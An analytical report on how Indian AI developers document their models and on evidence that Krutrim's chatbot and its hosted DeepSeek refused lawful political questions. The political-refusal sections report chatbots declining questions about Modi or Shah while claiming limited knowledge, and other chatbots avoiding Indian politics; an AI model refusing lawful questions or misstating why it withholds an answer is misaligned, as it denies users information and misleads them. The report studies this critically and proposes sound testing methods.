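Nasscom advises developers to disclose their data sources and document their safety tests. A company deploying a model needs somewhat more than that:

- The base model. A developer that starts from another company's model inherits its habits, its gaps and often its licence terms. If researchers later find a weakness in the original, everyone using a descendant needs to know.
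- The training data. Sources and languages show where a model is likely to be ignorant or prejudiced, and whether it may have memorised personal details. They also help a buyer judge whether the model saw the test questions during training.
- The intended use. A hospital needs to know whether the developer built and tested the model for medical questions or mainly for writing code.
- Safety tests with numbers. A refusal rate for each language, with the number of prompts and the definition of a refusal, shows a deployer how much filtering it has to add.
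- Known failures. Staff can check for an error that they expect, such as replies in the wrong language.
- The version history. Test results apply to one set of weights, so a deployer has to know which set it is using and when that changes.
- A contact for reports. Someone who finds a prompt that defeats the safeguards needs a private way to tell the developer, because a public post would also hand the prompt to people who want to misuse it.

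A developer can cover much of this briefly. *pretraining priors d26 sft* (2026), the card for a small research model, warns that the model has had no safety training, will comply with harmful requests and is not fit to deploy. *Indus 1.1B IT*, the card for a small Indian model for Hindi and its dialects (separate from Sarvam's Indus assistant), has headings for uses, risks, evaluation and a contact.

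### Krutrim's chatbot and the question of who made it

Analytics India Magazine reported that when Bhavish Aggarwal launched Krutrim in December 2023, he said it was "not just a wrapper on some existing API". A wrapper is an app that passes users' questions to another company's model and presents the replies as its own. He also denied that Krutrim had only fine-tuned someone else's model.

Soon after Krutrim's chatbot opened to the public in February 2024, users noticed that it named OpenAI as its creator. Analytics India Magazine's *Why Ola’s Krutrim is Showing OpenAI as its Creator* reports that Krutrim, replying on X to Pratik Desai of Kissan AI, said it had investigated and found "a data leakage issue" in an open-source dataset it had used for fine-tuning. Desai had suggested replacing OpenAI's name in the dataset with Krutrim's.

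This explanation is plausible. Public fine-tuning datasets often contain answers that ChatGPT wrote, and a model trained on enough statements like "I was created by OpenAI" will repeat them. But a wrapper could give the same answer, so users needed other evidence, and Krutrim had published very little. It had announced that it trained the model on two trillion tokens but had not described the dataset or the training methods. Analytics India Magazine's *Bhavish Aggarwal's AI Chatbot is High on Hallucinations* reported that the architecture was also undisclosed, which encouraged speculation that the chatbot was a wrapper. Ola had earlier declined to comment when the magazine asked for more information. CDO Magazine's *Kutrim AI Chatbot* (2024) also noted uncertainty about the underlying model.

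Anyone deploying a chatbot has reason to check whether it is a wrapper around another company's model. A wrapper sends users' conversations to that company, possibly abroad, and the company can change the chatbot's behaviour by updating its model.

The magazine's testers also found that the chatbot would not discuss OpenAI or rival models such as Llama, and concluded that Krutrim had programmed it that way. If they were right, this restriction could have hidden the mistaken answer without correcting the training that caused it. About a year later, the chatbot again told a user that a team at OpenAI had developed it, according to Candid.Technology's *Is Krutrim good enough to lead India into the AI age?*. Telecomlive's *Ola’s Krutrim faces fresh scrutiny* reported that this revived doubts about the underlying technology.

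By then Krutrim was blaming AI-written web text and the first model's small size, and it did not mention a faulty fine-tuning dataset. Both accounts could be true, since a model can pick up ChatGPT's phrases at more than one stage of training. Outsiders could have checked if Krutrim had published a list of the datasets.

Krutrim did give users a general warning in its terms of use that answers might be incomplete, incorrect or offensive, according to CDO Magazine. The company also acknowledged that its limited training data could cause "occasional inaccuracies or biases". But Aggarwal had promised that the chatbot would hallucinate less about Indian subjects than global rivals. He gave no error rates to support this, and Analytics India Magazine found that the chatbot confused Assamese with Bengali and Marathi with Hindi.

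### Krutrim's model releases of early 2025

Krutrim answered many of these questions a year later, when it released weights and model cards. The Hugging Face page for its first model dates from early February 2025. Anyone can run the downloaded model without an internet connection, so it can't be a wrapper, although outsiders still have to take Krutrim's word that the chatbot used the same weights at launch. The page is tagged "mpt", the name of a model design from the American company MosaicML. Borrowing a design is common and doesn't mean that Krutrim borrowed the weights, but it fits poorly with Aggarwal's launch claim that his team was changing the mathematics and algorithms of language models.

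Krutrim's model card for Krutrim-2, its second model, describes the architecture in detail but leaves the base model unclear. The company writes that it built Krutrim-2 "on the Mistral-NeMo 12B architecture", which could mean that it used Mistral's design but trained new weights, or that it trained Mistral's weights further. NVIDIA's *India Enterprises Serve Over a Billion Local Language Speakers* described Krutrim as developing its model "using Mistral NeMo 12B", which NVIDIA had helped to create. That wording, and a training period of at most two months, make it more likely that Krutrim reused the weights. Deployers have reason to ask Krutrim whether it did, because reused weights would carry over whatever Mistral's model had learned, including any undesirable behavior.

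The card is more useful on other points. It describes the kinds of training data, gives April 2024 as the knowledge cutoff and lists likely failures. Krutrim acknowledges that it took some rivals' scores from published figures, whose test conditions may differ from its own. But the release table dates the model to 31 January 2024, almost a year before training began. The year should presumably be 2025. The only contact route is an invitation to submit improvements on GitHub, which is a poor place to report a dangerous prompt because posts there are usually public.

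Krutrim's file history on Hugging Face shows 54 changes, including revisions to the model card after launch. An engineer can see from it which files changed and when, but a short note explaining why would be more useful to a buyer.

Krutrim (2025) describes the same model less carefully in its listing on AIKosh, the government's model library, claiming that Krutrim-2 "outperforms comparable models (5-10x its size) on Indic tasks". In the model card's results for ten standard Indian-language tests, Krutrim-2 beat Meta's Llama 3.3, which is about six times its size, on four and lost on six. That is a good result for a 12-billion-parameter model, but it doesn't support the listing's claim. Nine of the listing's information fields also read "N.A.".

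### Sarvam-M and the argument over downloads

The origins of Sarvam-M, released in May 2025, were clearer. *Sarvam-m Overview* (2025), a model card that NVIDIA wrote for the copy it hosts, identifies the exact Mistral model that Sarvam started from. It also describes the intended users as developers, researchers and others who want multilingual chat, coding and reasoning.

The card lists the link to the training data as "Undisclosed" but describes what the data contains. About a third of the training samples were in Indian languages. Sarvam translated 30 per cent of the coding, mathematics and reasoning prompts into those languages, and half of the other prompts. This information helps deployers because translated prompts tend to keep the assumptions of the people who wrote the originals. A model trained on them may write good Tamil but still misinterpret a question about a Tamil family's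 property dispute.

NVIDIA's card also shows why a buyer should look for the developer's own documents. Its results table covers eight models on European languages and has no row for Sarvam-M. The card refers to 11 Indian languages but names ten. It lists TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, among the tests used, but includes no refusal or toxicity results. The address for reporting problems is NVIDIA's.

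The public argument about Sarvam-M was instead about whether people wanted the model and whether it was original. Deedy Das, an investor at the American venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, pointed out that it had only 23 downloads in its first two days, according to Outlook Business' *Zoho's Sridhar Vembu Weighs In on Sarvam-M*. He contrasted this with Dia, a speech model by two Korean students that had about 200,000 downloads in a month. In Outlook Business' *Sarvam's Indic AI model*, Das called the result "embarrassing" and argued that nobody was asking for a slightly better Indian-language model. Agarwal (2025), in *Can Sarvam justify its $53 mn backing and govt mandate*, reported similar complaints that the model lacked originality for a company with so much private money and government support.

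The download figures are weak evidence. They compare two days with a month, the two models are built for different tasks, and the counts exclude anyone who used Sarvam-M through the company's API. StartupTalky, a business site whose community forum covered the dispute, put the two-day total at 334.

Co-founder Vivek Raghavan called the model an "important stepping stone" towards sovereign AI, StartupTalky reported. His colleague Aashay Sachdeva posted evidence of it answering engineering entrance exam questions in Hindi, and a commenter from AI4Bharat, an Indian-language research group, argued that the real work lay in the process. Sridhar Vembu of the software company Zoho also defended Sarvam, arguing that instant success wasn't necessary. Das partly changed his mind. *Silicon Valley critic takes U-turn on Indian startup Sarvam AI* (Gupta, 2026) reported that he wrote "I was wrong" in February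 2026, but he was praising Sarvam's speech and document-reading models, which are different products.

None of these arguments was about whether Sarvam-M refused dangerous requests. University researchers supplied the most careful figures in 2026, about a year after the launch.

### Sarvam's 30B and 105B

Sarvam announced its two larger models in February 2026 and released the weights in March. At the announcement, co-founder Pratyush Kumar said that everything Sarvam had built was "from scratch, with no data dependency", Business Today (2026) reported.

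The release post supports the first part of that claim. Sarvam AI trained the parameters from scratch, so the model isn't built on a foreign base model. Kumar overstated the part about data. Sarvam took some of its fine-tuning prompts from open datasets, although it produced the answers itself. It also used other developers' open models to filter out reinforcement learning tasks that were too easy or too hard. These choices are ordinary and sensible, and a buyer who knows about them can ask whether any of those datasets have known problems.

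The post is the most detailed account Sarvam has published of how it trained a model. It describes the architecture, the training stages and how the company allocated computing power during reinforcement learning, and includes a paragraph on safety fine-tuning. Its benchmark tables include results where rivals did better, such as on software repair, which CIOL, an Indian technology news site, also reported.

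The tables are more reliable than the text around them. Sarvam's text gives the 30B a score of 88.3 on AIME 25, a mathematics competition, but the table lists 80.0. The higher figure is the 105B's score, so someone probably copied it into the wrong paragraph. CIOL reported that the 30B trailed NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano on LiveCodeBench v6, a coding test, but in Sarvam's table it leads by 70.0 to 68.3. Neither error affects safety, but deployers should take figures from the developer's tables.

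### The releases of November 2026

Soket AI's *EKA-1 Technical Report* is unusually specific about how the company built its model. Soket pre-trained EKA-1 on 6.5 trillion tokens, drawn from a collection of 13 trillion. Makhana Mornings gave a figure of 7.5 trillion at the launch, which may include two later stages that trained the model to handle longer texts.

According to the report, the training collection covers 39 human languages and 100 programming languages. Evertiq reported that Soket designed the model to understand more than 100 languages, "including Indian, global and programming languages", but most of that total is programming languages.

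After pre-training, Soket trained EKA-1 with supervised fine-tuning alone, while most of the models in its comparison also had reinforcement learning. EKA-1 scored highest of the eight models on HumanEval, a coding test, with 95.1, but lowest on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, with 72.6. The abstract mentions the coding score but not the IFEval score, which appears in the chart on the opening pages. This matters because businesses control chatbots largely through standing instructions, such as not to reveal a balance until the customer gives a password. A bank using EKA-1 would need to enforce a rule like that in separate software.

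Soket has been more open about training data than the other developers. Soket AI's *EKA Pretraining Indic Corpus v1* (2025) is 458 gigabytes of text that anyone can download from AIKosh. Each passage has an identifier for its source, so a researcher can search for a particular newspaper or a person's name. At roughly four bytes a token, the corpus is about 115 billion tokens, or less than 1 per cent of the 13 trillion. Soket compiled it for a planned 120-billion-parameter model, and the AIKosh page doesn't specify how much of it was used to train EKA-1. The terms are also confusing, because the licence is described as "open source" but the licence field forbids commercial use.

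ZenteiQ's entries for its Dhīr models on AIKosh, which the library displays beside Krutrim's, include compressed copies that store each parameter in fewer bits so that the model fits on a phone or laptop. ZenteiQ reports that the smallest 5B version picks the same next token as the full version 91 per cent of the time. This figure is helpful, and few developers include one in a library listing. About one token in 11 therefore differs. Most of those differences will be harmless, but a refusal can depend on the first few words of an answer, so ZenteiQ and its customers should repeat any safety test on the compressed copy.

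Chariot-1 raises a similar problem because it comes in three sizes, with 10.7 billion, 1.7 billion and 745 million parameters (Faisal, 2026, *India Unveils Chariot-1, Its First Homegrown Foundation Models for 11 Languages*). A refusal rate for the largest would be a poor guide to the smallest, which has about a fourteenth as many parameters. The ministry's launch statement, as IANS reported it, has no safety results and concentrates on efficiency, including a 62 per cent gain in training speed from training the three sizes together. The article's headline is wrong to call these India's first home-grown foundation models, since Sarvam had released its own eight months earlier.

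### The launches compared

The table shows what a deployer can find on the pages named in the last column. "Partial" means the page gives too little information to act on without asking the company. A dash means the page is a press report, library entry or summary, and the developer's full documents may cover the item.

| Release | Base model | Training data | Intended use | Safety tests with numbers | Known failures | Version history | Contact | Page checked |
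|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krutrim chatbot, February 2024 | Partial | Partial | Partial | – | Partial | – | – | Reports by Analytics India Magazine and CDO Magazine |
| Krutrim-2, early 2025 | Partial | Partial | Partial | Absent | Partial | Partial | Partial | Krutrim's model card |
| Sarvam-M, May 2025 | Present | Partial | Present | Absent | Absent | Partial | Partial | NVIDIA's card |
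| Sarvam 105B, March 2026 | Present | Partial | Present | Absent | Partial | Partial | Absent | Sarvam AI's documentation page, with the release post for training and benchmarks |
| EKA-1, November 2026 | Present | Partial | Present | – | – | – | – | Abstract of Soket AI's report, and its corpus page |
| Dhīr 2B and 5B, November 2026 | Present | – | Present | – | – | Partial | – | ZenteiQ's AIKosh entries and IANS |
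| Chariot-1, November 2026 | Present | – | Partial | – | – | – | – | IANS |

Sarvam's 30B and 105B models share a release post, so they get the same marks for base model, training data and safety tests. Both also have model cards on Hugging Face, which a buyer should check before concluding that an item is undocumented.

Indian developers have become much clearer about where their models come from, perhaps because "sovereign" is now a selling point and a foreign base model would undermine that claim. They are still vague about training data, but so are many foreign companies. The *Inkling-Small Model Card* from Thinking Machines, an American developer, describes its data sources only as publicly available, acquired from third parties or synthetic.

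### When the weights change but the name does not

A program that uses a hosted model includes a model ID, such as "sarvam-105b", in each request. The company chooses which weights that ID refers to, so Sarvam AI could replace the 105B's original weights with Sarvam-105B-1711 without requiring customers to change their code.

Sarvam discloses the change at the top of its documentation page, which is better than making it silently. But the notice has no date, though the number 1711 may stand for 17 November. It also includes no reason for the update and no before-and-after results, so a customer can't tell whether Sarvam fixed a safety problem, made the model cheaper to run or improved its Hindi writing.

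Any of those changes could make the model refuse more or fewer harmful requests. Earlier test results describe only the old weights, so someone would have to repeat the tests to find out how the new ones behave.

The label alone doesn't identify everything that affects the answers. Sarvam offers a second model ID, "sarvam-105b-conversations", for voice agents and customer-service chat. The company describes it as a variant with further training but lists it under the same 1711 weights, so it is unclear whether the two models have the same parameters. The conversational model never reasons before answering, while the main one does so by default. If a bank tests the main model but uses the conversational one on its phone line, its tests don't cover the model its customers use. A useful safety result therefore includes the model ID, the weights, the date and whether reasoning was on.

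A customer can protect itself by keeping a fixed set of prompts and running them again after every update. Suppose that the old weights refused 80 per cent of 200 harmful prompts and the new ones refuse 70 per cent. Treating the two runs as separate samples, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how far chance alone would usually move it, is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points

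The ten-point fall is more than twice that, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A three-point fall could easily be chance, and the customer would need to test several thousand prompts to be confident about a change that small.

Offline copies have the opposite problem, because the developer can't repair them remotely. Hindustan Times' *Two government-backed startups release sovereign AI models* (2026) reports that Soket's and ZenteiQ's new models can run on air-gapped computers, which have no connection to outside networks. Nobody can change such a copy remotely, so test results stay valid, but a defence office using one needs someone to send it safety notices and a procedure for installing the corrected version.

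Sarvam has also withdrawn Sarvam-M from its API, so the university tests of that model no longer describe anything the API offers.

### What critics and developers are disagreeing about

Many complaints about these launches concern quality or value. Krutrim failed both arithmetic puzzles that Candid.Technology gave it, although DeepSeek also failed one of them. Das thought Sarvam-M was a poor use of a well-funded team's time. These complaints may matter to a buyer, but a model's quality doesn't determine how safe it is or how easily it can be misused.

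A more serious criticism is that developers claimed more than they had shown. Aggarwal promised fewer hallucinations without publishing a rate, Krutrim's AIKosh listing goes beyond the company's own test results, and Kumar's claim of "no data dependency" doesn't match Sarvam's account of its fine-tuning. These claims were about ability and independence, but they become a safety problem when a buyer relies on a model for tasks it can't handle.

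Krutrim's model card and Sarvam's release post leave out safety information such as refusal rates. This is a separate fault that better benchmark scores would not fix.

The developers have a strong defence in their openness. Sarvam, Krutrim and Soket have released model weights, which the best-known American companies keep private for their leading models, and Sarvam and Soket have explained their methods in detail. CFi.CN's *印度政府2700万重金支持 Soket本土AI模型突围* (2026) reports that Soket did this with a team of about 20 people and has no paying customers yet. It would be unreasonable to expect so small a company to produce the long safety reports that OpenAI or Anthropic publish with a major model. Open weights also let outsiders test the models, as the work on Sarvam-M showed.

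Outside testers may take a year to test a model, or may never test it, and until they do, each deployer has to run its own tests or go without. A basic refusal table is cheap to produce. Sarvam charges ₹25 per million output tokens for its 105B model. Running the Pilani researchers' 399 requests in each of six languages, at a generous 2,000 tokens per answer, would use about 4.8 million tokens and cost roughly ₹120. Paying native speakers to check the marking would cost far more, but still very little compared with training the model.

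## Testing a chatbot for political refusals

A political refusal happens when a chatbot declines to answer a lawful question about politicians, parties or the government's conduct. Krutrim and Sarvam have not published how often their chatbots do this, so the evidence comes from journalists and one research group who asked the chatbots questions and recorded the replies. Almost all of it concerns Krutrim and dates from 2024 and early 2025.

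### Krutrim's first answers on politics

Krutrim opened its chatbot to the public the same week that ministers were attacking Google over Gemini's answer about Narendra Modi. Within days, CDO Magazine reported that the chatbot tended to avoid questions containing certain keywords related to Modi or to Rahul Gandhi, a leader of the opposition Congress party. The magazine did not publish the questions or count the refusals.

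The chatbot would still discuss politics in general. Financial Express' *Krutrim AI rates itself 7/10 on political neutrality* (2024) reported that the chatbot linked Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) to the rise of Hindu nationalism and rated religious polarisation in India at 6 or 7 out of 10. The score in the headline is not evidence of neutrality, because the chatbot did not measure its own answers to produce it. But the BJP answer suggests that the early restriction depended on politicians' names rather than on the subject of politics.

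### Three questions from The Telegraph Online

In January 2025, people were testing the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek with questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre. Bose (2025) tested Krutrim in a similar way in *Everyone’s asking DeepSeek tough questions. Spare a thought for Indian Krutrim AI*, an article for the Indian news site The Telegraph Online. Bose asked the chatbot why India had slipped in the press freedom index under Modi, which criminal charges home minister Amit Shah had been cleared of, and why Ola's electric scooters were catching fire.

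The chatbot gave the same reply to the questions about press freedom and Shah, which was that its "current knowledge is limited on this topic" and the user was welcome to ask something else. When asked about the scooters, it recommended the websites of Ola Cabs and Ola Electric. Bose also got a standard reply to other questions about Modi.

A deliberate block is a more likely explanation than a lack of information. The press had covered both subjects for years, and Kallappa and colleagues describe Krutrim as having live web search, so a search should have found something. In Krutrim's own test, the later version of its first model declined at most about 13 per cent of questions. At that rate, two unrelated questions would both go unanswered about 2 per cent of the time (0.134² ≈ 0.018), though awkward political questions may be harder than average, which would raise the figure. If the block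 was deliberate, the reply also misled users about why they weren't getting an answer.

### The China Media Project's comparison

DeepSeek had released its R1 model with open weights, and on 30 January 2025 India's IT minister said Indian companies could host it. Krutrim offered a version on its cloud service. Yotta Data Services, an Indian data-centre company, used a smaller DeepSeek model for a free chatbot called myShakti. The Morung Express' *Yotta launches India’s first sovereign B2C AI chatbot ‘myShakti’* reported that a Yotta team developed the chatbot in four days.

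Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, compared the two services in Lingua Sinica's *Leapfrogging to Autocratic AI*. As controls, he used the original versions of both DeepSeek models on other companies' platforms. He asked each question twice. He also tried Krutrim's own second model, Krutrim V2.

| System | Modi and his government | China | India–China border |
|---|---|---|---|
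| Krutrim's version of DeepSeek-R1 | Refused, even when asked who Modi is | Detailed answers to sensitive questions | Disputed, with both countries occupying parts |
| Original DeepSeek-R1 | Detailed answers, including criticism | Refused to criticise China | Contested areas belong to China |
| myShakti | Listed criticisms of Modi in full | Repeated official Chinese positions | Inconsistent |
| Krutrim V2 | Critical answer on press freedom | Not reported | Not reported |

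Krutrim's DeepSeek replied that it did not have "a fully formed response" on Modi or on controversial events during his time in office. It refused to answer the question about India's fall in the press freedom index, though both the original R1 and Krutrim V2 answered it.

MyShakti behaved very differently, giving answers that read the same as the unmodified model's. It described China's human rights record in Xinjiang as one of "significant achievement and progress". When Colville asked about a decline in the press freedom index without naming a country, MyShakti answered about China. Asked several times who owns Demchok, a disputed area in the Himalayas, it sometimes repeated the Chinese claim and sometimes placed the area in Ladakh, in India. But it also said that critics call Modi's leadership "authoritarian" and object to his government's restrictions on civil liberties.

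Yotta presented myShakti as an answer to the minister's call to host DeepSeek in India and as a step towards self-reliance. Hosting the model in India gave Yotta control over users' data but did not change what the model had learned in China. The same applies to the Chinese models on Sarvam's Token Factory.

### Whether the block is in a filter or in the weights

When NDTV asked DeepSeek's own app about "Tank Man", the protester who stood in front of Chinese tanks in 1989, the app began to display an answer and then abruptly replaced it. The model had been able to answer, but a separate output filter removed the text.

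The Chinese positions in myShakti's answers must come mainly from the model's weights, because Yotta ran the model on its own computers and a copy on another company's platform gave matching answers. Developers also find such material hard to remove. In a separate article, Lingua Sinica reported that versions of DeepSeek described as "uncensored" still produced the claim that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times.

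Krutrim's DeepSeek is harder to explain because it refused questions about India that the original answered, and also answered questions about China that the original refused.

A filter could easily account for the refusals about India. If it returned a stock sentence whenever it detected Modi's name or a related subject, even "who is Modi" would fail. Hidden instructions to the model, or further training, could produce the same result. Krutrim wouldn't have needed to change the model's architecture, which is the design of its network, to block a topic, though Colville suggests that its coders adapted DeepSeek's "architecture".

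A filter can't explain the answers about China, because it can't write a detailed answer that the model withholds. Krutrim may have retrained the model, given it hidden instructions, or started from a copy that someone else had retrained. So Krutrim's service probably combined a change to the model or its instructions with a separate block on Indian politics, though the published replies can't confirm this.

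Krutrim V2's answer on press freedom makes it unlikely that the company was applying one filter to all its models. The DeepSeek block could still have come from a filter on that service alone, rather than from the model's weights.

Krutrim has also worked on political answers through training. *Pragyaan* (Rachamalla, Konakalla et al., 2025) describes the company's fine-tuning data for ten Indian languages. One category, "Indian Contentious Questions", covers politicians, geopolitics, states, languages and religions. A separate safety setting covers "sensitive or harmful" prompts, which the model should politely refuse or answer safely. If annotators put ordinary political questions under that setting, a model trained on the data could learn to refuse them. The paper came out after both tests, so it can't explain those refusals, but it is a reason not to assume that a political refusal from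 a Krutrim model comes from a filter.

Krutrim has published the weights of its first two language models, so anyone could put The Telegraph Online's questions to downloaded copies. If the models answered, that would suggest that the chatbot's other software was blocking the questions. But a tester couldn't put the questions to Krutrim's assistant again while it was offline.

### What two repeats can establish

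Language models choose words partly at random, so a chatbot may answer a question on one try and refuse it on the next. If it refuses half the time, a tester who asks twice will get two refusals in a quarter of such tests. Even if it refuses only 22 per cent of the time, the tester will get two refusals in about 5 per cent of them (0.22² ≈ 0.05).

This is only a minor problem for the main finding about Krutrim's DeepSeek, because Colville reports refusals across a wide range of subjects, and chance would be unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern. It is a serious problem for Krutrim V2, because he reports its answers on only one subject. By the same arithmetic, V2 could have refused that question up to 78 per cent of the time and still have answered twice. We can tell from those answers that V2 was able to criticise the government's record, but not how often it did so.

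The choice of questions limits the conclusions more than the number of repeats does. China Media Project published neither a full list of questions nor a count of refusals, and the Indian political questions it describes concern Modi and his government. Without the same questions about Congress or a regional party, the test can't show whether Krutrim was protecting the government or avoiding all politicians. The quoted replies are also in English, although Krutrim promoted its products mainly for Indian languages. A filter that blocks "Modi" in Latin letters might miss the name in Tamil script.

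The Telegraph Online's test had the same gap, because it included two questions about BJP leaders and none about their opponents. It also had no control, so a reader can't tell whether the underlying model would have answered the questions.

### Why Krutrim may have blocked these questions

Krutrim does not appear to have replied publicly to either test, and neither article includes the company's comment on the refusals. Its motives can only be inferred from what it blocked and allowed.

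Colville's explanation is legal pressure. He argues that the ministry's March 2024 advisory probably applied to Krutrim because it belonged to the large Ola group, while Yotta was exempt as a start-up. He adds that Krutrim's terms of use followed the advisory more closely than myShakti's did. But the exemption for start-ups existed only in ministers' remarks. Yotta is also an unconvincing example of a small outsider because, according to The Morung Express, its chairman is also chief executive of the Hiranandani Group, a large property business. Nor does legal pressure easily explain why Krutrim, under the same law, let its V2 model criticise India's record on press freedom.

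Fear of the ministry may still have mattered, even without a legal duty. After the row over Gemini, GZERO Media wondered whether AI companies would censor themselves on politics to appease local leaders. Aryan (2025) reported in *When AI chatbots talk up a storm in India* that by March 2025 ChatGPT and Gemini were avoiding questions about Indian politics and political leaders altogether. If companies as large as OpenAI and Google had decided that the subject wasn't worth the trouble, it would be unsurprising if Krutrim had too. This commercial caution also fits the early report about Rahul Gandhi, whereas a wish to protect the government does not.

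Caution can hurt a company commercially, though. Kapoor (2025) reported in *Unfiltered with Grok* that Elon Musk's chatbot Grok became popular in India partly because its answers on touchy subjects seemed unusually candid. According to Aryan, the IT ministry also investigated Grok after it swore at users in Hindi and named a legislator it had abused. A company that depends on the government's goodwill could reasonably decide to avoid such attention.

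The scooter reply suggests that Krutrim may have been protecting its parent company. Bhavish Aggarwal runs both Krutrim and Ola Electric, which had been embarrassed by scooter fires. The reply could also be a customer-service template that the chatbot used for any question about Ola, including refund requests. Asking the chatbot why a rival's scooters catch fire would help to distinguish these explanations. Until someone does, the only evidence of deliberate protection is the reply to one question. The harm to the user is clearer, because a scooter owner asking about fires needs safety information, and the reply contained none.

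A developer with any of these motives could use a crude keyword list. Such a list explains the 2024 reports well, since a question about the BJP got an answer while questions naming Modi or Gandhi did not. It also fits The Telegraph Online's results, because the two political questions named Modi and Shah. Krutrim's DeepSeek seems to have had a broader block that covered the government's record as well as individual names.

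The evidence suggests that Krutrim blocked political questions out of commercial caution, heightened by the Gemini row, and used crude tools to do it. None of these reports contains evidence that an official asked Krutrim to block anything.

### How political refusals differ from safety refusals

A chatbot should refuse to write a message calling for an attack on a mosque, but it should be able to explain what a court decided about a past riot. Although both requests concern communal violence, only the first is for help in causing harm.

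Safety tests can blur this difference if they group all sensitive subjects together. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test for South Asian languages, includes categories for hate speech and religious provocation. One example prompt asks why a religion's practices are "evil", and another begins by calling a group inferior. Declining to agree with either is a normal safety response. A buyer can't tell from a high refusal rate on such prompts whether the chatbot will explain an election result.

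*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) tested models on politically sensitive prompts built from censored or controversial content. It found that DeepSeek R1 and Meta's Llama 3.1 refused content with negligible malicious intent. Meta is an American company, so the problem extends beyond Chinese and Indian models.

Declining to give an opinion is different from withholding a fact, such as the charges that a court dismissed. Brookings found that Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer two political quizzes. Such quizzes usually ask people for their own views, and many users would be happy for a chatbot to have no stance on abortion or taxes.

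### The case for caution

Indian developers have good reasons to be careful with politics, particularly during elections. Bose noted that Krutrim's first chatbot struggled with questions about who formed the government in 2014 and who killed Mahatma Gandhi. Krutrim launched it less than two months before a general election, and a model that unreliable could easily invent a criminal charge against a candidate. A false answer in Assamese or Odia may also circulate for longer before a fact-checker sees it. Refusing does little harm by comparison, and the user can look elsewhere.

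The argument is stronger when the subject is communal violence. In the first hours of a riot, reports about who started it are often wrong, and a confident answer that blames one community could lead to reprisals. Even jokes can cause trouble, and Aryan recalls complaints that ChatGPT would joke about a god of one religion but not about figures from others. Gautam Shroff, a computer scientist at IIIT Delhi, told him that a developer can clean up a model during training and then have another model check its answers for obscenity, but can do little else.

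This argument supports narrow, temporary limits. During unrest, a chatbot could decline to guess who was responsible while still giving confirmed facts and official safety advice. During an election, it could direct questions about voting to the Election Commission. Tanmoy Chakraborty of IIT Delhi recommended in the same article that developers base their models' answers on authoritative documents, which would let a chatbot quote a court ruling on Shah instead of relying on its training data. The argument doesn't justify refusing to identify the prime minister, or telling users that the chatbot doesn't know about a subject the company has blocked.

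A company can also measure whether its chatbot's answers are balanced. In November 2025 Anthropic gave its latest model a score of 94 per cent for political "even-handedness" (Roytburg, 2025, *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*). The score needs outside checking because Anthropic was rating its own product, and it published the result while the Trump administration was campaigning against "woke AI". A published score is still more useful to a buyer than none, and Indian developers could publish a similar one for Indian parties.

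### Sarvam's Indus and BharatGen

No one appears to have published a comparable test of Sarvam's Indus assistant or a BharatGen chatbot in 2026. This is a large gap, because both developers receive public money and Krutrim has largely left the field.

The evidence is fragmentary. One user wrote online that a Sarvam model gave balanced answers to controversial questions about Indian politics. Other commenters discussed what they took to be hidden instructions for Sarvam's assistant, Indus, to treat Indian courts as authoritative and not to adopt foreign organisations' words, such as "pogrom", as its own framing. The text is unconfirmed, and instructions can change at any time. But if it was genuine, Indus might answer every political question and still slant some of the answers, which a count of refusals would miss.

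In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) distinguish "hard censorship", meaning refusals, error messages and canned denials, from "soft censorship", where an answer omits or plays down important facts. They asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. Most models showed one kind of censorship or the other, but rarely both. The censorship mostly suited each provider's domestic audience, and Colville found the same pattern in Krutrim's DeepSeek. The study included no Indian developers, and English was the only one of its languages widely used in India.

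### Designing a better test

A tester can write questions whose results will differ depending on why a company blocks politics. Each question should be lawful and have an answer in public records, and a lawyer should check any whose legality is in doubt.

| Questions to compare | What a difference would suggest |
|---|---|
| "Who is Narendra Modi?" and "Who is Rahul Gandhi?" | Protection of one side |
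| A question naming Modi, and the same one about "India's prime minister" | A keyword list |
| Criticism of state governments run by different parties, and praise of the same governments | A block on criticism, possibly of one party only |
| Fires in Ola's scooters and in a rival's | Protection of the parent company |
| A name in Hindi script and in Latin letters | A filter that recognises only some spellings |

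Matching the questions takes care because politicians' records differ. A question about criminal charges is serious for a leader who has faced them but almost meaningless for one who hasn't. A tester could instead pair leaders who have each faced an official inquiry.

The questions should also cover more than two parties. *Beyond Western Politics* (2025) examined how models associate Indian parties and leaders with good and bad qualities. It found that the BJP attracted the most positive and the most negative associations. Associations were mostly positive for former prime minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee, mostly negative for the two Gandhis in the test, and balanced for Modi. A tester who asked only about Modi might conclude that a model was even-handed and miss how it treated his opponents.

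Four languages would be a reasonable start, perhaps English, Hindi, Bengali and Tamil. The tester should ask each question ten times in each language, starting a new conversation every time and spreading the attempts over several days. With 60 questions, that makes 2,400 answers from each system. Native speakers should mark the answers without knowing which system wrote them, and record refusals separately from answers that omit facts on a list agreed beforehand.

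The most important part of the test is the control, in which the tester runs the same weights without the company's app, filters or hidden instructions and compares the answers with the chatbot's. Sarvam makes this possible by releasing its models openly. According to Artificial Analysis, both the 30B and 105B models can run with or without reasoning, so the tester should use the same setting as the product.

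The control must also use the same model version as the product, so a copy of the 105B downloaded in March is not a proper control for a product that runs the newer 1711 weights. If the newer weights aren't available, Sarvam could run the control itself while an outsider watches. Sarvam's API is a weaker substitute because it may have its own filters.

Recording the screen also helps. If an answer appears and then vanishes, as happened in DeepSeek's app, the recording is direct evidence of a filter.

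### A worked example

Suppose a tester puts 60 lawful political questions to an assistant in English and counts a question as refused if most of the ten attempts fail. The product refuses 42 questions, and the bare model refuses 6. The excess is:

42/60 − 6/60 = 70% − 10% = 60 percentage points

Suppose also that the product refuses all six questions that the bare model refuses. The other 36 are questions that the model can answer and the product withholds, which is two-thirds of the 54 that the bare model was willing to answer. Because both systems face the same questions, the standard error of the excess is:

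√(36 − 36²/60) / 60 ≈ 0.063, or 6.3 percentage points

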